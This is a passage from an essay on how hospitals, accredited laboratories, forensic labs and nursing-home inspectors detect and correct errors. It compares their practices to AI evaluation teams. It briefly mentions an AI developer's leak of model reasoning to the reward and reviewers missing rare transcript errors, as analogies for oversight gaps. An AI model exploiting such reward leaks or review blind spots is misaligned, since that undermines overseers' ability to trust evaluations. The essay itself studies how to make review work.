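The researchers suspected that the rule requiring surgeons to present every death and complication explained many of the differences. The rule could well explain why surgeons presented more errors, but it doesn't so easily explain why internists were less likely to call an error an error when a case included one. Internists spent much of their conference time listening to invited speakers, and Russell remarks that conferences outside surgery often became a presentation of an interesting case. An audience can learn a lot about a rare disease from such a presentation without hearing that the team diagnosed it late.

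The internists may also have found other people's errors easier to discuss. Four of their ten error discussions were about errors by other specialists, such as radiologists or surgeons, compared with nine of 80 in surgery. These numbers are small, and the 48% figure comes from only 21 errors, so its margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way.

In both specialties, the senior doctors who led the discussions seldom said explicitly that they were discussing an error or admitted one of their own. This may matter more than the difference between the specialties, because residents learn from senior doctors what it is acceptable to say. Robert Wachter, then chief of medical service at UCSF Medical Center, objected that many conferences had already improved by the time the study appeared. The observations are now 25 years old, so they are better evidence of how people can avoid discussing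 errors in a review than of what hospitals do today.

### Just culture and the charge that nobody is accountable

Since then, many hospitals have shifted the discussion from individuals to staffing, equipment, handovers and other working conditions. Russell thinks this has generally made conferences more civil. In an earlier article, *Improving surgery* (2013), he accepted that the change had exposed real flaws in hospital systems, but he questioned whether it had gone too far. Surgeons who used to be in charge were now members of a team. Critics ask who in particular has to do better if every error comes from the system.

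Just culture is an attempt to answer this question by making people answerable for their conduct, whatever the outcome. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who adapted the idea for hospitals, distinguished three cases. If someone makes an honest slip, the manager consoles them and looks for the conditions that made the slip likely. If someone has drifted into a risky shortcut without seeing the danger, the manager coaches them and asks why the shortcut was attractive. If someone knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk, the manager disciplines them.

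In the clot case, a doctor who forgot the drug during a chaotic handover would not face punishment. A doctor who habitually skipped the order form because everyone on the ward did would need coaching, as would the rest of the ward. A doctor who ignored repeated warnings from the pharmacist, or altered the notes afterwards, could face disciplinary action. For harder cases, the psychologist James Reason popularised the test of whether another competent person in the same position might well have done the same. If so, punishing the doctor will not protect future patients.

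Under this approach, people also remain accountable in another sense. They have to report the error, explain what happened and help prevent it from happening again, which is demanding even for a doctor who escapes punishment. Sidney Dekker, whose book *Just Culture* Steel and colleagues cite, particularly emphasizes what people owe to those they have hurt.

The reply is convincing for honest slips, because threats can't deter people from something they didn't choose to do. It is less convincing for shortcuts, because whoever judges what the doctor knew and how obvious the danger was usually knows the outcome. The same omission looks careless if the patient had a clot and trivial if the patient went home. In practice the line can be vague. A senior hospital leader in the study of voiceable concerns said the response depended on whether the clinician was a "repeat offender" or just having a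 bad day. A department could reduce the effect of hindsight by having someone who doesn't know the outcome classify the conduct.

There is little evidence on how well the approach works in conferences. Steel and colleagues describe a study of anonymous case presentations in which participants thought anonymity suited a just culture. However, it didn't change how educational they found the meeting or whether the discussion focused on systems or individuals. Xiong and colleagues include a hospital where voluntary reports of problems rose by 66% over seven years of conferences focused on patient safety. One would expect such a rise if staff had become less afraid, but it doesn't show that they made fewer errors.

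### What researchers have measured

Researchers can judge a conference by what the participants think of it, what they discuss, what they change afterwards or what happens to patients, but they have mostly asked the participants. *Measuring What Matters at Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) found that 29 of 43 studies used surveys. Steel and colleagues found the same in 13 of 16 studies, but they had excluded studies of clinical outcomes. They concluded that there was too little evidence to identify the best practice.

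Participants usually rate these conferences favourably. In *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences* (Lecoanet et al., 2016), 91% of the 698 participants surveyed across 54 French conferences were satisfied with how their conference worked. But people can enjoy a meeting without learning from it, and surveys of participants may miss those who stopped coming because they found it useless. Senior and junior doctors also don't always agree. After one surgical department in Xiong and colleagues' review redesigned its conference, the residents saw significant improvements but the senior surgeons did not.

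| What researchers measured | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' views | 91% of French participants were satisfied | Whether care became safer |
| Content of the discussion | Surgeons discussed 77% of errors as errors | Whether anyone changed anything |
| Action afterwards | Changes took 3–4 months with a dedicated subcommittee and 10–12 months without one | Whether the changes worked |
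| Patient outcomes | Deaths fell from 34 to 24 per 1,000 after an intensive care unit introduced audits and a conference | Whether the conference caused the fall |

Studies that track actions are more informative than surveys. François, Prate and colleagues followed 59 French conferences for a year to see which features were associated with real improvement projects (*Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, 2016). At least 19 studies have compared redesigned conferences with some form of control. Departments generally carried out more improvements after they updated the conference's objectives, standardised parts of it and attached it to a formal quality committee. The effects on what participants learned were inconsistent.

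The Ottawa model, which Calder and colleagues published in 2014, is one of the better-known standard formats. Steel and colleagues report that it selects cases with an error or bad outcome, an identifiable system problem and some potential for prevention, and that it includes training in how to choose them. This should keep out cases that are merely interesting. Joseph and colleagues think a whole hospital could use a single format, and some hospitals have tried this. Steel's organisation, an Australian health service with more than 14,000 staff, found in 2020 that it had no published procedure for its conferences and that they varied widely.

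### Why a fall in deaths proves little

Joseph and colleagues conclude that morbidity and mortality conferences reduce mortality, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Only five of the 31 documents they examined covered mortality, and they acknowledge that the data came from observational studies, in which nobody randomly assigned hospitals to hold conferences or not.

Xiong and colleagues' review includes two of the most impressive results. In the intensive care study, cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000 patients, and deaths also fell. In the other study, surgical mortality fell by 40% over four years after hospitals combined their conferences with a report card for each surgeon. Codman had wanted something similar, but these hospitals used the cards without punishing anyone. Both results were statistically significant, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation,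 but other causes are still possible.

In both cases, the hospitals introduced other changes along with the conference. The audits may have helped the intensive care patients, and the report cards the surgical ones. Surgery also gets safer over time for unrelated reasons. If deaths were already falling by 5% a year, for example, they would be 19% lower after four years without any conference, nearly half of the reported 40% improvement. That figure is also for gross mortality, which does not account for how sick the patients were. A hospital that starts referring its most difficult cases elsewhere will have fewer deaths even if its surgeons are no better.

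Hospitals often start a new programme after a bad year. Since a bad year is partly due to bad luck, the next one will probably be better whatever they do. This could affect Joseph and colleagues' finding that reviews can lower mortality in hospitals with "sub-optimal performance", because those hospitals are the most likely to have been unlucky.

Counts of complications can also mislead, because a good conference finds more of them. Joseph and colleagues report that structured forms captured more deaths and complications than the standard conference did. A department may therefore appear to get worse when it becomes more honest. An AI evaluation team would have the same problem if it judged its progress by the number of errors on its list.

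*The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* adds that researchers can't isolate a meeting's effect on general clinical outcomes, and finds no definitive evidence that conferences achieve their aims. The published figures don't show whether conferences save many lives or very few. A hospital group could get better evidence by introducing the conference to one department at a time, in random order, and comparing the departments that have it with those still waiting. Xiong and colleagues found that almost none of the existing studies used random assignment.

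### Features of the better conferences

The studies agree more about how to run a conference than about how much it helps. Xiong and colleagues recommend that departments choose cases by criteria set in advance, or from a register of complications, so that the choice doesn't depend on who volunteers. They also suggest a recognised facilitator and participants from several professions. For the clot case, the participants would include a pharmacist and someone responsible for the order form.

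Preparation and a standard format come up repeatedly in the research. Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Perioperative team-based morbidity and mortality conferences*, found that both, along with good facilitation, increased the benefits of conferences for whole operating teams. In the French survey, participants whose conference analysed cases thoroughly had about 2.3 times the odds of thinking that it improved safety. The plausible range is 1.1 to 4.7, so the true effect could be slight. Szostek, Wieland and colleagues (2010), in *A systems approach to morbidity and mortality conference*, gave residents a structured way to look for problems in the system. Xiong and colleagues report that the share of participants who found the conference educational rose from 61% to 95%.

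Some of these features may be signs of a good department rather than causes of one, so a manager who copies a successful department's agenda may not get the same frank discussion. Steel and colleagues suggest that a conference may need a culture of safety and committed clinical staff before it can work. They also warn that staff may resist a format imposed from above, particularly in specialties that see the conference mainly as teaching, and suggest letting staff identify the problems with their own meetings.

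Follow-up has the most concrete evidence. In the surgical department that set up a quality improvement subcommittee, changes took three to four months instead of ten to twelve. This was also a comparison within a single department, but the subcommittee could plausibly have sped things up because it made specific people responsible for the changes. Joseph and colleagues recommend that every conference start with the actions from the previous one, so that those responsible have to tell their colleagues what they have done.

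## Accredited laboratories and the tracking of nonconforming work

An accredited laboratory has to decide in advance who can stop work and who can restart it, and later check whether the fix worked, whereas a hospital conference can identify an error and end without making anyone responsible for fixing it. Outside assessors also inspect the laboratory's records. Laboratories accepted this scrutiny only gradually, after people began sending them identical samples and comparing the results.

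### How outsiders came to check laboratories

After the Second World War, the clinical scientist F. William Sunderman and several colleagues in Pennsylvania noticed recurring inaccuracies in their laboratories' results. They passed around blood serum to compare their analyses, according to WSLH Proficiency Testing's *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*. The results were surprisingly poor, so the state medical society asked for a wider check. In 1946, volunteer laboratories in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware tested 12 samples, and William Belk and Sunderman published the results in 1947. The laboratories often reported substantially different results for the same sample, and most of the results were unsatisfactory, according to *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008).

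The College of American Pathologists turned the idea into a national programme. *Seventy-five years of service* (Sullivan, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 1949 the College was sending samples to 650 laboratories, of which about 500 returned results. But participation was voluntary, and laboratories that did badly didn't have to change anything.

Brooke's *Quality Clinical Laboratory Services for the American People* (1970) pointed out that most US states and cities licensed barbers and beauty parlours long before they regulated the people who tested patients' blood. In 1965 a CBS television programme exposed poor work at some mail-order laboratories. David Sencer, the head of the federal disease centre, later told a Senate subcommittee that in several studies laboratories had got more than 25% of tests wrong. Some laboratories replied that the figure was too high, or that it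 applied only to other laboratories.

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967 required many laboratories that took samples across state lines to get a federal licence and pass regular tests. By January 1972, only 552 of the country's laboratories had licences, out of at least 15,000, according to *Clinical Laboratory Performance Analysis Using Proficiency Test Statistics* (Finkel and Rowen, 1973). Congress extended the rules in 1988 to nearly all laboratories that test patients, but exempted those that do only simple "waived" tests, such as measuring blood glucose with a portable meter.

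Two international standards developed separately from these laws. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories of every kind, from those in steelworks to crime laboratories. ISO 15189 is for medical laboratories and adds requirements about patients, such as how staff collect samples and report urgent results. To become accredited, a laboratory asks an outside body to assess whether it meets the standard and is competent to do the tests it lists. Accreditation is often voluntary, although some customers and governments require it.

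### From stopping the work to checking the fix

ISO/IEC 17025 covers nonconforming, or faulty, work in clause 7.10 and its causes in clause 8.7. The US accreditation body A2LA explains clause 8.7 through an invented case in *Corrective Actions* (2025). In it, a technician gets a tensile tester, a machine that pulls materials apart to measure their strength, back from calibration and puts it into use without verifying that it works properly.

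Under clause 7.10, the laboratory first decides whether to stop work and hold back reports. It must already have assigned the authority for this decision, so that doubtful results don't accumulate while staff argue over who can make it.

The laboratory then judges how serious the problem is. The 2005 edition of the standard, which NIST's *Internal Audit Checklist* reproduces, required this in general terms. The 2017 edition explicitly requires the laboratory to consider the effect on earlier results. In the tensile tester case, someone has to find out when the machine came back and which samples it has tested since. If the machine reads 3% too high, a steel bar that passed easily is still strong enough, but one that barely passed may not be.

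Next, the laboratory decides which results it can still accept. If necessary, it tells customers about the others and recalls the reports. A2LA's fictional quality manager recalls the affected work and orders new tests. The tester goes back into use only after the person responsible for restarting work approves this.

Clause 8.7 applies if the problem could recur or if there is doubt that the laboratory follows its own procedures. The quality manager looks for the cause by asking "why" five times. The technician thought that a calibrated machine was ready for use, because nobody had explained the verification process. That training was missed when the laboratory changed quality managers, and nobody noticed because the training checklist didn't mention verification. If the manager had stopped at the first answer, the obvious remedy would have been to tell the technician to be more careful,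 but the fifth answer leads the manager to improve the checklist.

The laboratory also has to look for similar cases. Here the manager checks whether other technicians had the training and whether staff verified all the equipment returned in the past six months. Anthropic needed a search like this in February 2026, when it had found a small leak of its model's reasoning to the reward but not the much larger one.

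The team then trains the technician and changes the checklist and procedures. Under the standard, the action should be in proportion to the problem, so a misspelt name in a report doesn't need a month of investigation.

Two months later, the general manager, who didn't run the repair, checks that staff have verified recently returned equipment and that a new technician has received the training. This is sensible, but a small laboratory, like a small evaluation team, may see too few cases in two months to tell whether an occasional error has stopped. It should wait for a set number of returns, not weeks. It could also lock each returned machine until someone enters a verification result, which would work even if a technician had missed the training.

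### A missing uncertainty estimate in Rhode Island

In March 2025, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) reassessed the Rhode Island State Crime Laboratory. *Rhode Island State Crime Laboratory 2025* (Bolz, 2025) lists nonconformities under 15 requirements. One was that examiners had recently reported gun barrel lengths without a current estimate of the measurement uncertainty (the range within which the true length probably lies), and that the laboratory had never estimated the uncertainty for the overall length of firearms.

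This can matter in a criminal case, because US federal law places special restrictions on shotguns with barrels shorter than 18 inches. Suppose an examiner measures 17.9 inches. If the uncertainty is 0.05 inches either way, the barrel is almost certainly too short, but if the uncertainty is 0.2 inches, the barrel could be 18 inches or longer.

The laboratory analysed the cause, evaluated the impact and estimated the uncertainty of both measurements with its current examiners. It also revised its procedure manuals and issued an amended report. ANAB then marked the nonconformity as resolved.

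The table shows how much of a good record ANAB made public for this case. Most of its fields come from the form in NIST's checklist. The fields for earlier results, similar cases and permission to restart are based on steps in the standard.

| Field | Published entry for the gun measurements |
|---|---|
| What happened, and which requirement it breached | Lengths reported without a current uncertainty estimate, which ANAB requires for all reported measurements |
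| Who found it, and when | ANAB's assessors, March 2025 |
| Priority | None |
| Earlier results affected | One amended report, but not how many the laboratory checked |
| Correction | New estimates and the amended report |
| Who allowed work to restart | None |
| Cause | None, beyond a statement that the laboratory analysed it |
| Similar cases elsewhere in the laboratory | None |
| Corrective action, person responsible and due date | Revised manuals, without a name or date |
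| Completion date, and who verified it | ANAB's statement that the matter is resolved |
| Effect of the action, date of the check and who made it | None |

Every closure note in the assessment contains the same sentence, "The laboratory performed cause analysis and evaluated impact", and none names the cause. The laboratory may well have recorded the missing details internally, but another crime laboratory can't learn from the notes why the examiners' estimate had gone out of date, or whether its own could too.

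NIST's form has separate dates and signatures for completing an action and for evaluating its effect, which makes it harder to close an entry as soon as someone has revised the manual. In Rhode Island, the closure notes for some of the other nonconformities mention a review of later reports and records to see whether examiners were using the new procedures, but the note on gun measurements doesn't mention one.

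### Open proficiency tests and their scores

A proficiency test is a sample with a known answer that a provider sends to a laboratory to check its results. In an open test the staff know they are being tested, whereas a blind test looks like ordinary work. For most of the tests that the 1988 law regulates, laboratories receive five samples at least three times a year.

The provider compares each result with an assigned value. This can come from a highly accurate reference method, from a group of expert laboratories, or from the average of all participants with the same kind of instrument. One common way to express the difference is a z-score:

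z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value, and σ is the standard deviation that the provider accepts as reasonable for this test. In an example from Finkel and Rowen, a laboratory reported 185 milligrams of cholesterol per 100 millilitres, while 63 reference laboratories averaged 166.5. If the provider sets σ at 8 milligrams, z is 18.5 / 8, or about 2.3. The laboratory would then get a warning, which by the usual convention applies to scores between 2 and 3 in either direction. Under the same convention, scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, and scores beyond 3 in either direction require action.

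Whether the laboratory passes depends heavily on σ. With a σ of 10 it would pass, and with a σ of 5 its score would be 3.7. A provider that bases σ on how much laboratories disagree will therefore be lenient when most of them are poor. A better basis is the accuracy that the result's purpose requires.

US regulators use fixed limits instead of z-scores. The limit for cholesterol is 10% either way, so the result above, which is 11% too high, would fail. A laboratory usually needs at least four acceptable results out of five to pass. If each of its results has a 10% chance of falling outside the limits, it will still pass 92% of the time (0.9^5 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4). One round of tests can detect a laboratory that is badly wrong, but will usually miss one that is moderately unreliable.

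Laboratories also found ways to do better on open tests than in their daily work. Some gave the samples to their most experienced analyst, or ran them several times and reported the average. Averaging four runs halves the random error. Others compared answers with another laboratory before submitting them. The rules under the 1988 law prohibit these practices, but test samples still tend to arrive in different containers and with different labels from ordinary samples. Open testing is therefore better evidence of what a laboratory can do than of what it usually does. Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, considers it difficult to show that the two are equivalent.

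Proficiency tests typically don't reveal whether a nurse labelled the wrong tube or a doctor received the result too late. They also can't reveal a bias shared by all instruments of one kind if the assigned value is the average for that kind. Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath if its second readers tended to miss the same mistakes as the first readers did.

### Whether accredited laboratories make fewer errors

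The College of American Pathologists both accredits laboratories and runs proficiency tests, so it can compare accredited laboratories with others that take the same tests. *The Validity of Proficiency Testing* (Lawson, Tholen and colleagues, 1995) made this comparison across several thousand laboratories and found that the accredited ones had fewer unacceptable results in every specialty and every year from 1991 to 1994.

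| Unacceptable results | Accredited, 1991 | Not accredited, 1991 | Accredited, 1994 | Not accredited, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1.36% | 2.62% | 0.74% | 1.71% |
| Bacteriology | 4.37% | 7.60% | 2.94% | 4.52% |
| Immunology (measured quantities) | 2.01% | 3.10% | 1.50% | 2.83% |

With so many laboratories, chance can't explain the gap in chemistry. But better laboratories may be more likely to seek accreditation. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful and get 1% of results wrong, while the other half get 3% wrong. Suppose also that four fifths of the careful ones apply for accreditation, but only one fifth of the rest do, and that accreditation itself changes nothing. The accredited laboratories would then get 1.4% wrong and the others 2.6%, which is almost exactly what the College found in 1991. Lawson and colleagues acknowledged that their studies were not designed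 to explain why accredited laboratories did better.

Compulsory testing largely avoids this problem, because laboratories can't choose whether to take part. Finkel and Rowen analysed data from 268 licensed laboratories over the first two years of testing under the 1967 law. They found no meaningful change in average accuracy for any of 13 blood measurements, such as glucose and cholesterol, but the laboratories' results became more consistent with one another for most of the measurements.

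Finkel and Rowen averaged the signed differences from the correct value, so a laboratory that was 10% too high cancelled out one that was 10% too low. If the average stays the same but the results move closer together, the typical laboratory still gets closer to the correct value, unless most laboratories share a large bias.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Laboratories that took the tests voluntarily also became more consistent, often by a larger margin, so the threat of losing a licence was probably not the main cause. Because both groups took the tests, the study can't separate the effect of testing from other possible causes, such as better instruments.

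*A Proficiency Test Assessment of Clinical Laboratory Capability in the United States* (Finkel and Miller, 1973) compared laboratories under the federal programme with others. About 1,000 laboratories volunteered to analyse two shipments of samples. The federally licensed laboratories misidentified 7.6% of the bacteria, compared with 16.5% at other large laboratories, but they did no better than the others in blood chemistry and blood counts.

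Finkel and Miller concluded that federal testing had apparently improved microbiology considerably but had done relatively little for the other two fields. If the licensed laboratories had simply been better run, they would probably have done better in all three, so the uneven results make the effect on microbiology more believable. However, some licensed laboratories may have specialised in microbiology. The comparison was also imperfect because some of the other large laboratories had to take state-approved tests.

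In the College's data from a separate testing programme, 7.4% of participants' routine chemistry results were unacceptable in their first year of participation and 5.6% in their fourth. But researchers found that calendar time had a clear effect on chemistry results, while experience with the programme had at most a weak one. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from changes that affected all laboratories, such as automation.

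More recent comparisons are smaller and their results are mixed:

- *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality* analysed 691 results from laboratories that look for gene variants in colorectal cancer, and found no link between accreditation and overall scores. Accredited laboratories made 47% fewer analysis errors when the test for one gene was new, but over a longer period the difference was no longer statistically significant.
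- In *Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise on radioanalytical characterization*, accredited and unaccredited laboratories were equally close to the correct values for radioactive materials. The unaccredited ones had acceptable precision more often, by 71% to 54% on one material and 64% to 55% on the other.
- *Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* compared two testing programmes for food laboratories. In the United States, where ISO accreditation was uncommon, laboratories failed to detect over 5% of the pathogens in the samples. Mainly accredited laboratories in the UK and Europe missed a similar share.
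- At a health centre in Addis Ababa, scores on blood tests rose from 84.2% to 100% after the laboratory adopted accreditation standards, according to *Medical laboratory accreditation in a resource-limited district health centre laboratory*. This was a single laboratory with no comparison group.

The cancer study looked at several outcomes, so its one positive result could be due to chance. The result is still plausible, because formal procedures for introducing a test should help most while staff are still learning to use it. If the effect is real, it is encouraging for AI evaluation teams, which often introduce new tests.

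Comparisons like these can also make accreditation look less useful than it is. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests* found good results among both accredited and unaccredited laboratories that test food for fungal toxins, and suggests that many unaccredited laboratories already work to similar standards. Peterson and colleagues add that laboratories use published test results to choose between methods, and that poor methods tend to lose customers unless the manufacturer improves them. Even a laboratory that never takes a proficiency test may therefore get a better instrument.

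Some studies of whole hospitals have used a stronger design that measures performance many times before and after accreditation. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* found this design in only four of 14 studies. One of the four found that compliance with quality measures fell immediately after the accreditation survey, which suggests that some staff had made a special effort for the inspectors. A similar study of laboratories could follow their error rates for several years as they gain accreditation at different times.

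Outside testing probably helps laboratories find and fix some errors, and the microbiology result is the best evidence of this. It is still unclear how much accreditation adds to the testing.

### What accreditation certifies

Accreditation certifies that a laboratory was competent to do the tests on its official list when the assessors visited, but not that any given result is right. Some reports from a Rhode Island laboratory claimed accreditation for polymer analyses and a trigger-pull measurement that weren't on its list. The laboratory amended the reports and explained the limits of its accreditation to its staff.

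The assessors also see only a sample of the records, so they can easily miss a rare but serious error, as Anthropic's transcript reviewers could. Some accredited forensic laboratories have missed serious errors in their own work.

A laboratory can also resolve a nonconformity without making its results more accurate. Rhode Island's examiners had reported some fire debris analyses as inconclusive, which the standard method they used did not allow. The laboratory stopped reporting inconclusive results, which brought its reports into line with the method. But examiners will still get ambiguous samples, and the closure note contains no evidence that they now judge those samples correctly.

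A team can follow its procedure and still be wrong, as METR was about its time horizons. ISO/IEC 17025 offers some protection because it requires laboratories to validate the methods and software they develop. But an assessor would have needed a good knowledge of statistics to ask METR for a test that exposed the problem with the penalty term.

Laboratories can also go through the required steps without learning much. *Common pitfalls in ISO/IEC 17025 assessments*, published by the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, describes typical examples but doesn't say how common they are. At one laboratory, a technician who was under too much time pressure to do the required checks recorded some information incorrectly. The laboratory put the cause down to human error and reminded the technician to take more care, but the technician still had too little time. Another laboratory used the same internal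 audit checklist every year, and its audit reports hardly changed. Its auditors weren't watching how people actually worked. Both laboratories had the paperwork that the standard requires.

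## Forensic laboratories: accreditation without detection

A crime laboratory examines drugs, blood, bullets and other physical evidence for the police and the courts. Its mistakes can help send the wrong person to prison, so defence lawyers and judges have good reason to look for them. But three American laboratories made serious errors that their quality systems did not detect. The laboratory in Washington, DC was accredited at the time. The FBI Laboratory had a quality plan but no accreditation, and the Houston police laboratory was accredited only after its failures became public.

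### A quality plan at the FBI

The FBI Laboratory had no formal quality plan until November 1992. Before that, each unit managed quality in its own way, mainly through on-the-job training, proficiency tests and review by the unit's chief. *Part Two*, the background chapter of a 1997 report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the plan came about.

In September 1991, an internal committee told the FBI Laboratory's director that the laboratory could meet accreditation standards if it made some changes. Within a week, the committee added that several units had not put recently approved policies into their manuals. One committee member then watched outside inspectors assess a different laboratory. The inspectors were so much more thorough that the FBI concluded its own review had "lacked sufficient depth".

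The FBI based its new plan on the accreditation standards. In 1994, the director sent the policies out again and asked every unit chief for a memo on compliance, which a chief could write without re-examining any cases. But two reviews later that year found that units were applying the plan inconsistently.

Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist at the FBI laboratory, had complained for years that colleagues drew unsupported conclusions and testified about matters outside their expertise. The Inspector General began to investigate in 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Faulty Testimony, Practices Found in FBI Lab Probe* (1997) reported that examiners had given inaccurate testimony at trials over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the 1989 bombing of an Avianca airliner, and that staff had done shoddy analysis or ignored procedures in scores of other cases. But the investigators found no perjury or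 fabricated evidence, according to the Associated Press' *Inspector Says FBI's Lab Botched Major Work* (1997). They also cleared most of the people Whitehurst had accused, and warned against extending the findings beyond the cases they had examined in three units.

The laboratory had missed an earlier chance to find some of these problems. In 1989, a prosecutor who had just lost an explosives case complained that an FBI examiner's analysis was deficient. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The FBI Laboratory*, a unit chief then reviewed 200 of the examiner's cases, found numerous administrative shortcomings and recommended a more thorough review. Administrative faults are the easiest kind to find in a file, but finding out whether the chemistry was right requires checking the analysis itself.

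After the 1997 report, the FBI agreed to seek accreditation, which it received in 1998. A few years later, a biologist in its DNA unit skipped the negative controls (blank samples that reveal contamination) for about two years and hid the omission. A colleague working late discovered it by chance. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the biologist's appraisals had been "exceptional". Another examiner had warned that the biologist lacked the skills for the new DNA method, but the laboratory was short of staff.

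Correcting old results also went badly. From 1996 to 2004, a task force reviewed cases that involved 13 criticised examiners. The Inspector General's *Assessment of the 1996 DOJ Review of the FBI Laboratory* (2014) found serious deficiencies in that review and described a defendant who was executed before the task force reached the case.

### Known fraud and unknown errors in Houston

Michael Bromwich, the Inspector General in 1997, later investigated the Houston police laboratory. Journalists at the television station KHOU had exposed its problems in late 2002, according to case summaries on the anonymous website Forensic Legibility. The laboratory closed its DNA section that year after an audit.

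Bromwich's team examined more than 3,500 cases and found that the laboratory had mishandled hundreds of them, according to an Associated Press story quoted in Grits for Breakfast's *Inspector* (2007). He judged the laboratory's blood-typing work from 1980 to 1992 "generally unreliable". Off the Kuff's *The final HPD lab report* (2007) quotes a press account in which Bromwich called for further work on the cases of up to 600 defendants, 14 of whom had already been executed.

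Two drug analysts had also reported results for tests they never did, a practice known as drylabbing. The police knew about some of this by June 2000, when they reviewed all 574 cases that one of the analysts had handled. They did not review the other analyst's cases, "for reasons unknown" (Houston Police Department, 2005).

The city raised the laboratory's budget and reviewed its staff's pay. By June 2007, the laboratory was accredited and had replaced all its senior managers and DNA staff. But the two-year, $5.3 million investigation did not establish whether the errors had affected any convictions. In the Innocence Project's *Houston lab probe leads to more questions*, Bromwich said somebody still needed to find out. City and county leaders rejected his proposal for a special master, an outside official who would have overseen that work. In 2014 an independent agency, the Houston Forensic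 Science Center, took over from the police laboratory.

### The accredited laboratory in Washington

The Washington laboratory's accreditation covered firearms examination and was due to last until the end of 2022. Its examiners had wrongly connected a defendant to cartridge casings from two murders in 2017, according to Criminal Legal News' *D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences Firearms Examination Unit Under Fire*. Prosecutors pursued the error, and in April 2020 they brought in three outside experts, who produced four reports (Budowle, Carroll and Weller, 2022, *Audit Team Review of SNA Report*). In the last report, dated 18 March 2021, the experts wrote that they had no confidence in the firearms unit's results.

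According to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General, the laboratory's leaders refused to cooperate with the audit and described the dispute as a personality conflict with a prosecutor. They repeatedly cited their accreditation as evidence that nothing was wrong. The office was a party to the dispute, but it made a fair point that accreditation was not designed to uncover this sort of misconduct. Assessors depend on the records and explanations a laboratory gives them.

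The accreditation body, ANAB, had reviewed the firearms unit separately at the laboratory's request. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB WebEx Board Meeting Minutes* (2021) record that an ANAB vice president presented this review to the laboratory's advisory board on 15 January. On 2 April, ANAB (2021) suspended the whole laboratory's accreditation, citing credible evidence that the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information" from ANAB's assessors and engaged in fraudulent behaviour. Some employees had raised concerns long before, according to WTOP's *Long before latest DC crime lab troubles, some employees raised concerns* (2021).

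ANAB relied heavily on the prosecutors' experts, so its letter only partly confirms their findings. SNA International, a consultancy that the mayor hired, gave another opinion, recommending an overhaul of the laboratory and a review of casework from the firearms and fingerprint units, according to DCist's *Report details systematic failures at DC crime lab*.

The suspension stopped all the laboratory's forensic work, including DNA and drug tests. The laboratory regained partial accreditation only in December 2023, according to WTOP's *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation* (2023). Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges in more than two-thirds of arrests by the city's police in 2022, and the head of the prosecutors' office blamed this partly on the lack of drug testing. An accreditation body may hesitate to suspend a laboratory if it knows the suspension will do so much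 damage.

### What nursing-home inspectors do with a thousand rules

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "ritualism" for keeping up a practice while forgetting its purpose. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied a similar idea to inspection. He argued that political demands for accountability had spread auditing into medicine, teaching and many other fields, and that much of it amounted to "rituals of verification". A minister who announces a new audit after a scandal can reassure the public whether or not the audit finds anything.

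Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, who accompanied nursing-home inspectors in the United States, England and Australia, describe the idea in much more detail in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007). At one very poor American home, inspectors had previously insisted that each resident's care plan include goals. The staff had complied by writing goals such as keeping food out of a purse on three days out of seven. The plans met the requirement, but the residents were no better off.

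Inspectors can be ritualistic too. New York introduced a protocol that had inspectors judge from the patient's chart whether a pressure sore was healing. One inspector watched the care itself, saw that it was inadequate and concluded that the sore was getting worse. An official evaluation of the protocol counted this as an error because the inspector had done more than the instructions required.

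Braithwaite and colleagues blame part of the problem on the way rules accumulate. After a scandal, legislators can easily add a rule, which gives campaigners and journalists a visible result. Nursing homes also ask for more specific rules because they find vague ones unfair. Inspectors get no extra time to check the added rules. By the late 1980s, American inspectors had about 1,000 federal and state rules to check, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards. If an inspection took 40 hours, an inspector would have 2.4 minutes per rule in America and 77 minutes per standard in Australia.

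American inspectors coped by noting whatever seemed wrong, looking for a rule to cite, and marking the remaining rules as met without reading them. One team in Chicago saw dietary problems that looked too serious to investigate before its report was due, so it marked all the dietary rules as met and left the problems for a dietician, who found many violations two weeks later.

Australian teams discussed the evidence for and against compliance with every standard, and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. When separate inspectors rated the same homes, their total scores agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93 to 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings under the more specific American rules agreed poorly. Total scores tend to agree better than ratings on single rules because disagreements can cancel out, which may explain part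 of the gap. High agreement also doesn't show that the ratings were correct, since both inspectors can be wrong.

Maltby disputed the theory in *There is no such thing as audit society*, a reply to Power's original paper. Power (2019) later qualified the theory in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, accepting that auditing does not inherently undermine what it measures and may even improve it. The Australian inspections are a good example of a check carried out with its purpose in mind.

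### Ritualism, fraud or too little money

Any failed quality system is easily called ritualistic, so the term needs a test that separates ritual from fraud and lack of resources. In a ritualistic laboratory, people sincerely complete the required steps and take this as proof that the results are sound. In a fraudulent one, somebody knows that a record is false. In one that mainly lacks resources, staff know which checks they are missing and would do them if they had the time or equipment.

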